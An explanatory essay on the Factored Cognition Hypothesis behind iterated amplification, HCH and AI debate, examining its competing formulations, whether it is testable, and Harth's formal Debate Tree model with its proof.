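# The Factored Cognition Hypothesis and Whether It Is One Testable Claim

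## What factored cognition is and what the hypothesis says

Factored cognition is a way of solving a cognitive task by breaking it into many small, mostly independent tasks, each done with little context. To answer a hard question, a person asks several easier ones, which other people answer, perhaps by asking easier ones still. Only the person who asked the original question needs to know its purpose. Ought (2018), a nonprofit research group, named the idea, and AI safety researchers took an interest because two proposals for training powerful AI systems depend on it. The Factored Cognition Hypothesis is the informal claim that people can keep splitting any question into easier subquestions whose answers settle it, until each is easy enough for a person to answer. This wording can be read as more than one claim, and the writer Rafael Harth has since stated separate, more exact versions for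 idealised forms of the two proposals.

### Judging answers nobody can check

An AI system learns from a signal that marks some of its outputs as better than others. In the board game Go, this signal is easy to get because anyone can see who won, however strong the players are. For most of what people want from AI, it is harder to get. In *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, Harth gives the example of a system that makes long-term economic decisions. The effects take years to show, which is far too slow for training, so somebody has to estimate in advance how good the decisions are. This works while the judge understands the matter better than the system does, but once the system is more capable, the judge's estimate is no longer of much use.

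Human demonstrations have a similar limit. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained that a system trained on demonstrations learns to do what people can do and has no obvious way to get further. A system trained on people's ratings of its attempts can go further, but ratings also fail when nobody can follow the details of the work. Shah borrowed an example from Paul Christiano, the researcher behind much of this line of thought. A system trained to write novels combines plot points and passages from five books in a library, and the result looks original. A supervisor who doesn't know which books the system used would have to read the entire library, perhaps a million volumes, to be sure nothing was copied, even if the system had read only ten.

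Factored cognition is one response to a judgement that is too large for any one person to make. Perhaps many people can each make a small judgement, and these can be combined into the large one.

### The workspace

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's main page, starts with a thought experiment. A person with a computer can answer many questions in fifteen minutes, but someone who has never studied the relevant physics can't answer "What does a field theory look like in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken?" In the thought experiment, that person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is equally able and motivated, also has fifteen minutes, and runs so fast that its answer seems to arrive immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. Each copy then gets 100 copies of its own.

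Two layers of helpers make a tree of 10,101 people who together think for about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. A third layer brings the total to roughly 250,000 hours, yet no one in the tree thinks for more than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to find out which tasks such a tree could do and which, if any, it could not.

To turn this into a procedure, Ought designed the workspace, an isolated place where one person works on one question. That person can write notes on a scratchpad, ask subquestions, or reply. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for someone else, who has the same options but sees only the subquestion, not the problem it came from. Replies go back to the person who asked the subquestion, and that person either asks another or writes an answer.

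Each worker is new to the problem and has only a short time in a workspace, fifteen minutes for instance, so whatever carries over from one step to the next has to be in writing. This matters because someone who spends a month on a problem builds up hunches and vague memories of failures that they never write down, and a machine that learns from records of the work cannot learn from what the records leave out. Ought's more formal description goes further and treats the worker as a function with no memory, which takes the current contents of a workspace and returns a single action, such as one subquestion. On that description, the person who reads the answer to a subquestion need not be the person who asked it.

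Each workspace also comes with a budget, which the worker divides among the subquestions. The budget keeps the tree finite and forces the worker to choose which parts of a problem deserve the most effort.

Some objects are too large to fit in a message. A worker who wants to know why a novel's protagonist crashed the car cannot paste the novel into the question, and a helper asked for an essay may not have room to send it back. Ought addressed this with pointers, which are short references inside a message to another object. The reader can open a pointer if needed or pass it along unopened. Pointers let people work in a way that is closer to programming than to conversation. For example, a worker who receives a pointer to an instruction and a pointer to a long list can, without opening either one, have helpers apply the instruction to every item on the list.

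For example, suppose the top-level worker, Ana, is asked for 12 × 17 and has a budget of five further workspaces. She knows that 12 × 17 equals 10 × 17 plus 2 × 17. She assigns one workspace to 10 × 17 and gets back 170. She assigns three to 2 × 17. The helper who takes that question works in one of the three and uses the other two to ask for 2 × 10 and 2 × 7. He gets back 20 and 14, and replies 34. Ana uses her last workspace for 170 + 34 and answers 204.

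Ana split the question and had to know that the split was sound, meaning that the answers to the smaller questions determine the answer to the larger one. She did very little arithmetic and checked none. The helper who worked out 2 × 7 did not know it was part of a larger multiplication. If that helper had written 15, the tree would have returned 205 even though everyone else had reasoned correctly.

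Multiplication is an easy case because the rules of arithmetic guarantee that the split is valid. Ought's early examples also included the Fermi estimate, a rough calculation of an unknown quantity from guesses at its components. To estimate how many piano tuners work in a city, a worker could ask for upper and lower bounds on the population, on the share of households with a piano, and on how many pianos one tuner can service in a year. Those answers narrow the estimate but don't give an exact number. Someone also has to decide, without a rule to follow, that these are the right components.

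### Iterated amplification, HCH and debate

Trees for serious problems may be far too large to staff. Shah remarked that all the people on Earth working together could not run some of them. Training schemes that use factored cognition therefore try to get the tree's result without running it.

**Iterated amplification** is Christiano's scheme, which Harth explains through a person called Hannah. A model first learns to imitate Hannah's answers to questions, ending up slightly worse than she is but enormously faster. Hannah then answers new questions by handing subquestions to the model, and does better than she could alone. A second model learns to imitate Hannah working with this assistant and then replaces it, and the cycle repeats. Shah illustrated this with invented numbers in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, from 2019. In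 his example, a person at capability level 5 yields a model at level 4, the person reaches level 8 with many calls to that model, and the next model comes out at level 7. Every gain depends on decomposition, because Hannah has to break a question that is too hard for her current assistant into pieces it can manage and then assemble the answer. If she can't do that at some level of difficulty, the scheme may stall there.

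**HCH**, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is what iterated amplification would produce if every imitation were perfect. After a few rounds, Hannah is consulting a model that imitates Hannah consulting a model that imitates Hannah, and so on. Christiano described the limiting case in 2016 as a person with access to a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had access to the same machine. The result is an idealised tree of copies, usually of unlimited depth, in which each copy can ask others below it. *Humans consulting HCH*, Arbital's version of the same text, presents HCH as the best precisely specified model so far of a person's "enlightened judgment". Here, HCH serves as a standard for judging real models. A real model falls short of the tree wherever imitation fails, so if the tree cannot answer a question, training a model to imitate it gives no reason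 to expect that the model can.

In **debate**, which Geoffrey Irving proposed, two copies of an AI system argue before a human judge. One gives an answer and an argument for it, and the other picks a step and claims that it is wrong. The first must defend that step without changing the subject, and the second then attacks part of the defence. They continue until the disputed point is small enough for the judge to settle. For example, one debater might claim that 12 × 17 = 214, because 10 × 17 is 170 and 2 × 17 is 44. The opponent challenges the 44. The first debater replies that 2 × 10 is 20 and 2 × 7 is 24, and the opponent challenges the 24. The judge can now decide the whole debate by knowing that 2 × 7 is 14, without being able to do long multiplication. If the disputed step had been correct, the judge would have ruled for the first debater on the whole question, because an able opponent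 would have attacked the weakest step. This inference fails if the opponent is weak, since a weak opponent may miss an error elsewhere in the argument.

Iterated amplification and debate assume the same kind of tree, but people inspect different parts of it. In iterated amplification, as Shah put it, the person looks at one question and the subquestions directly beneath it. In debate, the judge follows a single path from the top to the bottom. That path is short even when the tree is huge. If every question splits into two, a tree with a billion questions is only about thirty levels deep. In amplification, Hannah has to come up with the pieces herself or use the model to look for them, whereas in debate the AI systems propose the pieces and the judge at most has to check whether they fit together.

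The tree of human judgements is meant to produce a training signal that people have grounds to trust. The schemes must also make AI systems more capable to be worth using, but a developer who cared only about capability could skip the tree and train a system on any score that is easy to compute. In iterated amplification, the argument for trusting the signal resembles a proof by induction. If the current assistant answers honestly, and Hannah splits questions and combines answers soundly, then her answers are good ones to train the next assistant on, and that assistant should also answer honestly provided the training itself introduces no dishonesty. Any bad answer would have to come from a series of steps that a person had each endorsed. Ought's researchers said in 2018 that this is far from a guarantee, but they thought it a much better starting point than judging finished answers that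 nobody understands.

The hypothesis matters because people need a signal they can trust on questions they could not have answered themselves. How far the signal extends to such questions depends on how far questions can be broken into smaller ones.

### The names, and two wordings of the hypothesis

The idea is older than either name. Christiano described HCH two years before Ought published *Factored Cognition*, a review of the technical background, in March 2018. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also attributes its definition to Ought in 2018. By July of that year Ought had released two prototypes. Mosaic was a web application for building trees of questions and answers with pointers, and Patchwork was a command-line program meant as a sounder foundation for Mosaic's successor. Ought had so far run only informal tests in which a single user filled in the whole tree,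 which left out the isolation between workers that makes the method hard. It ran experiments with many participants later.

Ought's 2022 tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, keeps the old definition nearly word for word, but the workers are now language models and the decompositions are programs that Ought calls recipes. The purpose is still supervision, since a model that reasons in explicit steps is easier to oversee than one that gives only a result.

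In all of these texts, Ought treats factored cognition as an open question, exploring whether people can solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from workers who don't know the big picture. Other researchers seem to have turned this question into a named hypothesis in conversation. The earliest easily traceable use of the full phrase is Shah's, in the 2019 podcast. He had just described the trees that iterated amplification and debate rely on, with perhaps ten minutes of human work at each point, and asked whether they could solve hard problems. The factored cognition hypothesis, he said, is that they "can in fact solve arbitrarily complex tasks". His example of a demanding test was to give people who know no differential geometry ten minutes each and have them solve the last problem in a differential geometry textbook that none of them has time to read.

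A year later Shah gave a fuller version, which says that "any tasks that we care about" can be split into easier subtasks, and that anyone who can do all the subtasks can do the original task. Repeating this builds a tree of smaller and smaller tasks, ending in tasks that a person could do in a day or, more ambitiously, in a couple of minutes.

In *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, Harth states the hypothesis more tightly. He says that any question can be split into easier ones, and that once those are answered, "the answer to the original question follows". He adds that one might hope repeated splitting ends in questions that smart people can answer in fifteen minutes.

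Both versions say that work on easier problems is enough to handle a hard one. Both are also claims about all cases of some kind, so a single question that can't be decomposed would refute either version, if anyone could show that it really can't be. The versions differ in several other ways.

Harth's sentence covers every question, while Shah's 2020 version covers the tasks people care about, a set with no agreed boundary. A contrived puzzle that cannot be split at all would refute Harth's version but might not refute Shah's.

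They also disagree about how the lower levels must support the upper ones. In Harth's version, the answer has to *follow* from the answers to the subquestions, as 204 follows from 170 and 34. Shah requires only that doing the subtasks make the main task doable. One of his examples is the task of being an effective chief executive, where he suggests the first subquestion might be what important things a chief executive should think about. A good answer would help a lot, but nothing about how to run the company follows from it until further questions use it. Under Harth's wording, it can therefore be at most one part of a larger decomposition.

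Both versions are less precise than they look about the tasks at the bottom of the tree. Shah's smallest task takes anywhere from a couple of minutes to a day. Harth's main sentence sets no maximum difficulty for the smallest questions, and the word "easier" doesn't imply one. If difficulty fell from 100 to 75 to 62.5 and so on, halving its distance to 50 each time, subquestions would get easier at every level but never easy enough for a person who can only manage difficulty 40.

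The most consequential difference between these statements is whether they concern the existence of a suitable decomposition or what people can solve by decomposing. Harth's statement and Shah's from 2020 are about whether suitable pieces exist. Shah's from 2019 is about what the trees can solve, and a tree of people can't solve a problem unless the people in it come up with the pieces. Harth notes that a decomposition might exist that Hannah is not smart enough to find, and he gives this as one motive for debate.

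In the 2020 episode Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the chance of "the factored cognition thing basically working out" at 30 to 50 per cent. Shah called that reasonable and said that after a day's thought his own estimate might be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. Much of that spread is uncertainty about how far thinking can be divided up, but some of it must come from the wording, because people can picture different versions of the hypothesis. One person may assume that each worker at the bottom of the tree has a day and that someone else has already found the pieces to divide the problem into. That version is much more likely to be true than one in which each worker has two minutes and no help.

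## Why critics say there is no single hypothesis

Harth began a sequence of posts on factored cognition in 2020, and while writing it he concluded that there is no single "Factored Cognition Hypothesis" and rejected the phrase. In *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth (2020) wrote that he was working alone and had just finished a master's degree, whereas Ought had at least five members who had worked on the problem for several years. He used mathematics and reflection on how people think, while Ought mostly ran experiments. He reported that writing the sequence had changed his views significantly.

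Other critics also find the hypothesis hard to pin down, but for different reasons. Some think the name is ambiguous because it stands for several claims, each of which may be clear. Others think the claim is vague, like "the soup is hot", which is neither true nor false until someone says what counts as hot. Separate names and clear definitions would fix these problems, but a claim could still be untestable if no finite number of observations would show whether it is true.

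### One name, several claims

Harth argues that the hypothesis is ambiguous by comparing a professor with a student. A debater who argues for a true answer is like a professor, who already understands the answer and picks the statements that show most clearly why it is right. A person in an HCH tree is like a student, who doesn't know the answer yet and asks subquestions, hoping to get closer to it. Both would break up 987 × 123 in the same way, but they would approach a proof that there are infinitely many primes differently. The professor would go straight to the key step, that anyone with a finite list of primes can construct a prime missing from the list. Many students who had never seen the proof would not think to ask about that.

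To make the difference exact, Harth compared HCH with Ideal Debate, his version of debate in which debaters of unlimited ability follow a fixed format. Both schemes need an explanation, which he defines as a list of statements that together imply the answer. An ideal debater can go through every possible explanation and choose the one that is easiest to check. Suppose that a million explanations exist, that only one is simple enough to use, and that a person in an HCH tree can look at a hundred picked at random. The debater always finds the usable one, while the person finds it once in ten thousand attempts on average. Real people don't search at random, and a large tree makes many attempts, so HCH may do far better than this. But that isn't guaranteed, so one scheme could succeed on a question where the other fails.

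Harth replaced the hypothesis with two, one for Ideal Debate and one for HCH. The first becomes a definite claim once someone specifies a person and a set of questions. The second also needs a time limit and a communication channel. He tried to give HCH a fuller mathematical treatment but gave up, because the person in the tree does the decomposing and a model that abstracts the person away leaves nothing to describe.

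Shah made a similar distinction in a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay in which the researcher Abram Demski looked for an argument for debate that does not depend on factored cognition. In Shah's weak version, every question has a tree of decompositions that people can check, and the strong version also requires people to find the tree themselves. Demski wrote that he was unsure whether HCH deserves to be the gold standard for good answers. He added in the discussion that followed that everyone else seemed to accept the arguments for debate, and that he worried some of those arguments did not exist.

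The idealised tree also causes confusion. In *Epistemology of HCH*, Adam Shimi wrote that many people, himself included, sometimes find the various uses of HCH confusing. He set out to separate the perspectives one can take on the concept rather than explain it again.

People also disagree about what the tree is supposed to match. In its 2018 presentation of the project, Ought asked whether factored cognition can match the ability of one person working over time on essentially all important tasks, and then whether large enough trees can outdo other systematic ways of solving problems. Factored cognition could equal one person and still lose to other methods. In a later online exchange, a sceptic asked where people had got the idea that HCH would bring the same benefits as a human thinking for a long time. One supporter answered with the example of choosing where to buy a house. Someone with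 unlimited time could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities, and someone with many copies could send one to each and have them report back. Another supporter did not know where the idea had come from and suggested instead that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert. The sceptic found this clearer, because thinking for a long time is only one way of being capable.

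Harth gave different forecasts for different claims. He put the chance that Ought would fail a demanding test with a tree of people at 85 per cent, and he thought he would have said 50 to 60 per cent before writing the sequence. He was fairly optimistic about debate, giving it about an 80 per cent chance of not failing for fundamental reasons.

Ambiguity is the mildest of the three faults, since each of the claims may still be true or false. The claims may also be either all true or all false. Shah noted that a tree of people might find a good decomposition by searching through all possible ones. The weak version would then imply the strong one, although this depends on how much computation is allowed. Christiano and Irving expected amplification and debate to succeed or fail together. If they were right, using one name for both would do little harm.

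### Terms that the hypothesis leaves open

Even if somebody picks one of these claims, for instance that a tree of people can answer every question, at least eight things are still open.

- The set of questions, which might be every question or only the important ones.
- The person. An expert brings skills that a newcomer can't acquire in a short session, and Harth thinks that the tree cannot add many. If mastery takes something like 10,000 hours of practice, nobody in the tree will reach it by working there.
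- The time each person has. Ought gave people ninety seconds per workspace in some trials.
- The message channel. Workers might exchange only a few hundred characters or send pointers to entire books. In weak HCH, a worker asks each helper once and then loses contact. In strong HCH, the worker can return to the same helper and direct others to that helper. Harth analysed weak HCH for most of his sequence and later counted this as a mistake, because Christiano regards strong HCH as the normal scheme.
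- The size of the tree, which may be a few dozen people or have no limit.
- Whether brute force counts, meaning that the tree finds an answer by trying all possibilities, at a scale that nobody could run or imitate.
- Who chooses the decomposition: the workers, an expert or a pair of AI debaters.
- The standard of correctness.

Demski argued that Shah's weak version is clearly false as stated because of its standard of correctness. If Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates and no evidence of the meal survives, "fish" is the true answer to a question about that lunch, but no argument, however long, leads to it. Shah replied that debate would not produce "fish" and that he had used "correct" in a confusing way. He usually hopes to get the answer that people would want an AI system to give if they knew everything the system knows. By that standard, the right answer is that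 nobody can tell from the available information.

Demski also warned against defining "correct" as whatever HCH would answer. The claim about decompositions would then lose its interest, and the claim that HCH answers every question correctly would be true by definition. A usable standard has to be independent of the tree, but argument must still be able to establish whether an answer meets it. The standard also has to specify how confident people must be. In Ideal Debate, a judge who is only 80 per cent confident in the final statement rules against the debater who made it. One reader of Harth's posts doubted that so strict a rule could work outside formal mathematics, because few statements in other fields are completely true.

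The verdict on a single exercise can change greatly with these settings. Ought's presentation described a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook as an especially challenging kind of case. A reader would normally reach it after solving many simpler problems and building up concepts and rules of thumb. Harth's example, from the ninth chapter of a linear algebra textbook, is to prove that no linear transformation T of seven-dimensional space makes T² + T + I nilpotent. Here I is the transformation that leaves every vector unchanged, and a transformation is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every vector into zero.

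Because seven is odd, every such T multiplies some non-zero vector by a real number λ. T² + T + I then multiplies the same vector by λ² + λ + 1, which equals (λ + ½)² + ¾ and is therefore positive. Applying T² + T + I repeatedly therefore never sends this vector to zero.

| Who does the work, and under what rules | Does the tree solve the exercise? |
|---|---|
| One mathematician with fifteen minutes | Yes, without any decomposition |
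| Newcomers who only check a proof that an expert has split into steps | Probably |
| A few dozen newcomers who must find the proof, with ninety seconds and 400 characters each | Almost certainly not |
| Newcomers who must find the proof, with thirty minutes each and the freedom to return to earlier helpers | Unknown |
| Newcomers in a tree of unlimited size that may try everything | Yes, with certainty |

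Newcomers have a good chance of checking a ready-made proof because most of its steps require little of them. Harth splits the proof into seven claims. One, that λ² + λ + 1 equals (λ + ½)² + ¾, needs only school algebra. Another requires looking up a theorem, but not understanding why it is true. Only two require learning a concept from the field, such as "nilpotent".

Finding the proof is much harder, since a newcomer who asks what "nilpotent" means has taken only a small step towards it. Harth predicted, with 85 per cent confidence, that Ought would not succeed at a task roughly equivalent to the hardest exercise in a textbook using a structure like strong HCH, if the participants were unfamiliar with the material and had at most thirty minutes each. These settings are close to those in the "Unknown" row. People can check the forecast because Harth specified the task, the people, the time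 limit and the channel, though he did not specify the size of the tree.

The certain "yes" in the last row requires no mathematical talent. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language with a fixed set of symbols and mechanical rules for every step. The tree goes through all strings of symbols, shortest first, and helpers check whether each string obeys the rules, so the tree will find a proof if one exists. With fifty symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of a thousand characters. Nobody could run a tree that large, but an idealised tree has no size limit.

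Even with a named setting, such as a time limit, the strength of the hypothesis depends on how the sentence is worded. The claim that one time limit is enough for every question is stronger than the claim that each question has some time limit that is enough. The second claim is weak because a few months of ordinary study is enough for most textbook exercises. The depth of the tree raises the same issue. Shah pointed out that if debates have a fixed maximum length, the hypothesis must say that every question has a checkable tree no deeper than that. He presumed that this version is false, though he was arguing from the version without the limit.

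### When the hypothesis excludes almost nothing

Question-answering trees can run any algorithm, not only a brute-force search for a proof, a property called computational universality. Ought demonstrated this with Affable, a program for recursive question-answering that stores people's actions and reuses them when the same situation comes up again. Derek Elkins, who wrote Affable, used it to carry out the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that consists only of functions but can express any computation. He evaluated two very small expressions, one that applies a function returning its input unchanged and one that picks the first of two inputs. His actions covered every kind of step that an interpreter for the language needs, so Affable could then evaluate all other expressions without human help, including exponentiation and infinite loops.

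A tree of people can solve any problem that a program can solve, provided someone supplies the program. Ought had already concluded in its presentation that when the framework fails on a problem, it fails because people working in short sessions could not come up with the program, since the framework could have run it. Elkins already knew how to build an interpreter when he asked his two questions, so his demonstration gives no evidence about whether strangers with a few minutes each could have worked out how to build one.

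Chess illustrates the same point without any programming. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from some position. If the game is over, the worker answers from the rules. Otherwise, the worker asks a helper about each position that a legal move would produce. On White's turn, the answer is yes if at least one helper says yes, and on Black's turn, all of them must say yes. A deep enough tree plays perfect chess, even though each worker knows only the rules. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are around 10¹²⁰ possible games of forty moves a side, so this tree too is far too large for people to run.

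If such trees count, the hypothesis excludes little except questions that no algorithm can answer and questions with missing information, like the one about Plato's lunch. It would then be nearly always true and give a developer no reason to trust iterated amplification. Harth rules these trees out because no trained model could imitate them.

Shah was not convinced that Harth should disallow brute force. He took the hope of iterated amplification to be approximating a massive tree, perhaps with about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) people. Each round of training adds a level to the tree, so 99 rounds would be enough if every imitation were perfect. He expected imperfect imitation to multiply the number of rounds by perhaps a hundred, which still seemed reasonable to him. In a tree that large, he wrote, the reasoning need not look like an individual person's, and methods closer to brute force become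 much more feasible.

This argument shows that the ban on brute force needs a sharper definition, but the number of rounds is a poor guide to what is feasible. A game of forty moves a side makes a tree only eighty levels deep, so by the same arithmetic eighty perfect rounds would cover all 10¹²⁰ games. Making the rounds perfect is the hard part, because the final model would have to hold, in compressed form, the result of searching all those games. Considering thirty legal moves in one position is ordinary thinking and searching 10¹²⁰ games is brute force, but where the boundary falls between them depends on how much a learning system can compress, which can't be determined from the wording of the hypothesis.

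### Claims that no experiment could settle

Even after someone fixes all eight settings, the claim that every question in some unlimited set has a good decomposition raises another difficulty because of its logical form: *for every* question *there is* a decomposition.

Karl Popper, the philosopher who proposed falsifiability as the mark of a scientific theory, pointed out that observations can refute an "all" claim but not prove it, and that the reverse holds for a "there is" claim. One white raven refutes "all ravens are black" and proves "there is a white raven". No number of black ravens can settle either claim, because a white one may be somewhere nobody has looked. A claim that combines "all" and "there is" can be neither proved nor refuted in this way. A standard example is the claim that every substance has a solvent. Dissolving gold confirms the claim for only one substance, and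 failing to dissolve another doesn't refute it, because an untried solvent might still work.

John Watkins, a philosopher in Popper's tradition, examined such "all-and-some" statements in the 1950s. One of his main examples was determinism, the doctrine that every event has a cause. He argued that evidence can count in favour of such a doctrine but cannot falsify it, and that these doctrines influence which kinds of theory scientists look for.

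The existence version of the hypothesis is an all-and-some statement, meaning it claims that for every question there is some way to split it up. A team that fails to split up a textbook exercise has shown only that it did not find a way, and a team that succeeds has dealt with only that exercise. Successes on harder and more varied questions should make people more confident in the hypothesis, as Watkins allowed, but they cannot prove it.

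The hypothesis's all-and-some form rules out a decisive experiment but not a proof. Euclid proved that for every prime number there is a larger one, which is a statement of the same form. A proof about decompositions would need an exact account of which steps a person can check. Harth's model includes a function that assigns each statement a difficulty for a given person, but the model takes that function as given, and nobody knows how to compute it for a real person. A refutation by argument is easier to imagine. In Demski's Plato example, the missing information shows that the lunch question has no decomposition, so nobody has to search for one.

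Limiting message length and tree size also makes the claim refutable, in principle, for a particular question. If no message may exceed 400 characters and the tree may contain only a fixed maximum number of workspaces, the number of possible decompositions is finite, and somebody could try them all. But with 100 different characters, there are 10⁸⁰⁰ possible messages of full length, so the test is impossible in practice.

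The search version is easier to attack, because it says that a specified tree answers every question in the set, so one wrong answer from that tree would refute it. In practice, though, nobody can run the idealised tree, and the failure of a small tree doesn't show that a much larger one would fail. Supporters can also change the specification after a failure. In an exchange on why bureaucracies do badly at complex tasks, a critic objected to replies that the humans in HCH can just do something to avoid each problem. If that is always the reply, the critic argued, then the scheme depends on a giant unstated list of things that humans must do, and others need the whole list before they can evaluate it. Without the list, the claim becomes "under some specification, the tree answers every question", which no single failure refutes.

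Harth said his 80 per cent for debate was inflated, because debate might break down over practical difficulties before anyone discovered a fundamental flaw. He suggested something closer to 60 per cent for Ideal Debate itself, and called that estimate untestable. Real debaters have limited ability, so if a real debate produces a wrong answer, the debaters may have been too weak. If it produces a right answer, the question may have been too easy to expose a flaw.

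Modest experiments also leave the causes of failure uncertain. Ought reported that some volunteers in its early trials could not have solved the puzzles even without splitting them up, which made it harder to tell whether decomposition had caused a failure. Ought called the trials exploratory, meant to improve its methods, and did not offer them as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

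### A research programme instead of a hypothesis

Supporters reply that Ought and Christiano offered a line of research and that critics are judging it as a finished claim. Christiano uses "factored cognition" as a name for mechanisms, and a mechanism is neither true nor false, so the useful question is when it works. Ought's 2018 presentation similarly asked how decomposable cognitive work is, in general or for specific problems, and with or without strong limits on the capability of the resulting system. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who gave the presentation, later wrote that he should have defined the term more precisely, as the name of a research question.

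On this view, factored cognition resembles what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a research programme, in which researchers keep a central idea through many failures and change the assumptions around it. Lakatos considered a programme healthy if these changes lead to new predictions that turn out to be right, and failing if they only explain away the latest bad result. The complaint about the unstated list is serious by this standard. If supporters answer each objection to HCH by adding to what its people must do, and the tree gains no ability that anyone can demonstrate, the programme is failing.

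A loose central claim can still help researchers choose what to work on. Someone who believes that every question decomposes has a reason to try the cases that look worst, just as someone who believes that every event has a cause keeps looking for one after others have stopped. Ought chose its challenge problems because they seemed likely to stretch the method. One was solving puzzles that people give up on at night and solve in the shower the next morning, and another was checking a politician's statement, where people seem to rely on impressions they find difficult to put into words. Ought also wanted to try personal questions, such as where to go on holiday, which require the system to keep up a conversation.

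Shah defended this choice of hard cases when Harth asked him about experiments with people. Harth suggested that, on Shah's view, amplification could work even if nobody ever showed a group of newcomers solving the hardest exercise in a textbook. Shah agreed. He did not expect a small number of people to solve such exercises without additional tricks, and he doubted that Ought did either. From early on, Ought had talked about getting larger trees by automating some of the decomposition or reusing earlier work. As Shah understood it, Ought was trying things that would help build a case for safety if they succeeded, not looking for a test whose failure would imply that factored cognition cannot work.

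That is a sensible way to spend a small organisation's time, but it means that outsiders can learn much more from a success than from a failure. Some outsiders expected more. In the exchange about long thinking, one participant had the impression that Ought was founded to test the hope that a big chain of short thinkers could be comparable to one human thinking for a long time. Christiano, who sat on Ought's board, replied that this was what he had in mind, and added that nobody knew whether it would go well.

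The research-programme reply explains why Ought's experiments didn't aim at a verdict. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to train a powerful system with iterated amplification or debate, because the argument for trusting the result depends on a definite claim being true. That claim doesn't have to cover every question. According to one supporter, the larger safety scheme assumes in particular that the question "How good is the AI's proposed action?" can be broken into parts of manageable size. This still covers a wide range of questions, since a system might propose almost anything. But the developer chooses the judges, how long they have and what they can send one another, and a wrong answer under those conditions counts against the scheme the developer plans to use.

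## Does a good decomposition exist?

Harth's hypothesis for Ideal Debate is the existence version in its most exact form, and stating it takes four definitions.

### Statements, difficulties and trees

In Ideal Debate, a proposer answers the question and explains the answer. A challenger then points to one statement in the explanation. The proposer either explains that statement as well or ends the debate, which it must do after finitely many rounds. A human judge then tries to verify the last statement the challenger pointed to. The proposer wins if she succeeds, and the challenger wins if she fails or can't decide.

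An **explanation** of a statement s is a list of statements whose last member is "the others on this list imply s". Because the inference is on the list, anyone who rejects s has to reject something on the list, and the challenger can attack a bad inference just as they would a bad fact. Harth saw no sharp line between facts and inferences. For example, the axioms of set theory imply that there are infinitely many primes, so an argument about this is strictly speaking all inference, though most of its steps feel like ordinary facts.

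A **Cognition Space** is a pair consisting of the set of everything that a particular person h would regard as a statement and a function d that gives each statement a positive number, its difficulty for h. Difficulty here means how hard the statement is to verify, which may be much harder than understanding it. Most people understand the claim that any finite list of primes leaves one out, but few could confirm it unaided. Inferences have difficulties too, so the space also determines which arguments for a statement are easy for h. Only comparisons between difficulties matter, so Harth sets the scale so that 1 is the greatest difficulty h can handle.

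A **Debate Tree** is the proposer's complete plan. The answer is at the top, with its explanation underneath. Each statement that the proposer would explain further has its own explanation below it, and so on down. Each statement gets at most one explanation, because the proposer has to commit to it. If a statement has none, the proposer would end the debate there.

A **path** is a route the challenger can take through the tree, from the answer down to a statement without an explanation. (Harth's written definition lets a path stop earlier, but his proof requires paths to go all the way down.) The difficulty of a path is the difficulty of its last statement, because that is the only statement the judge has to verify.

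The challenger wants the judge to fail, so it takes the hardest path. The proposer knows this and picks the tree whose hardest path is as easy as possible. Harth's hypothesis for a person h and a set of questions Q is that this path is always easy enough:

for every question in Q, minₜ maxₚ d(p) ≤ 1

Here t ranges over all Debate Trees with the correct answer at the top, and p over the paths through t. Harth assumes that each question has one correct answer.

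Suppose the correct answer has difficulty 5, far beyond what the judge can evaluate, and has two explanations. Explanation A consists of statements with difficulties 0.4, 3 and 0.6, and the statement with difficulty 3 can itself be explained by statements with difficulties 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Explanation B consists of a fact with difficulty 0.2 and an inference with difficulty 2. The proposer can choose among four trees.

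| Tree | Statements the judge may have to verify | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation B | 0.2, 2 | 2 |
| Explanation A, going no further | 0.4, 3, 0.6 | 3 |
| Explanation A, with the statement at 3 explained | 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.9 |

The best tree scores 0.9, so the hypothesis holds for this question. Without the explanation of the statement at 3, the best score is 2 and the hypothesis fails, although the judge could still verify two of the three statements in A.

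Looking only one level down is misleading here, because B looks better than A at that level. The number of statements doesn't matter by itself. A thousand parts at 0.9 score as well as five at 0.9, but a single part at 1.1 makes a tree fail. Long explanations can still score worse, because the inference from all the parts to the answer is also one of the statements and may be very hard to verify.

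### Building answers up from below

Harth's one theorem describes the same thing starting from the bottom of the tree. Let D₀ be the set of statements with difficulty at most 1, which the judge can verify directly. D₁ adds every statement that has an explanation lying wholly in D₀, D₂ adds every statement that has an explanation lying wholly in D₁, and so on. Let D be the union of these levels. The theorem is that the hypothesis holds for h and Q exactly when D contains the answer to every question in Q. In the example, the statement at 3 enters at D₁ and the answer at D₂.

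The proof shows by induction on k that a statement belongs to Dₖ exactly when it has a Debate Tree, at most k explanations deep, in which nothing left to the judge has difficulty above 1.

- For k = 0 the tree is the statement alone, so both conditions say that its difficulty is at most 1.
- Suppose the claim holds for k, and take a new statement in Dₖ₊₁. It has an explanation whose members all lie in Dₖ, so each member has a suitable tree of depth at most k. Hang these trees under the statement. Every path through the result ends inside one of them, at something the judge can verify.
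- Conversely, take a suitable tree of depth at most k + 1 and cut off the top. This leaves a suitable tree of depth at most k for each member of the explanation. All the members therefore lie in Dₖ, which puts the statement at the top in Dₖ₊₁.

The levels exclude circular arguments. If two hard statements have no support except each other, neither enters D. Debates limited to k rounds reach only the statements in Dₖ.

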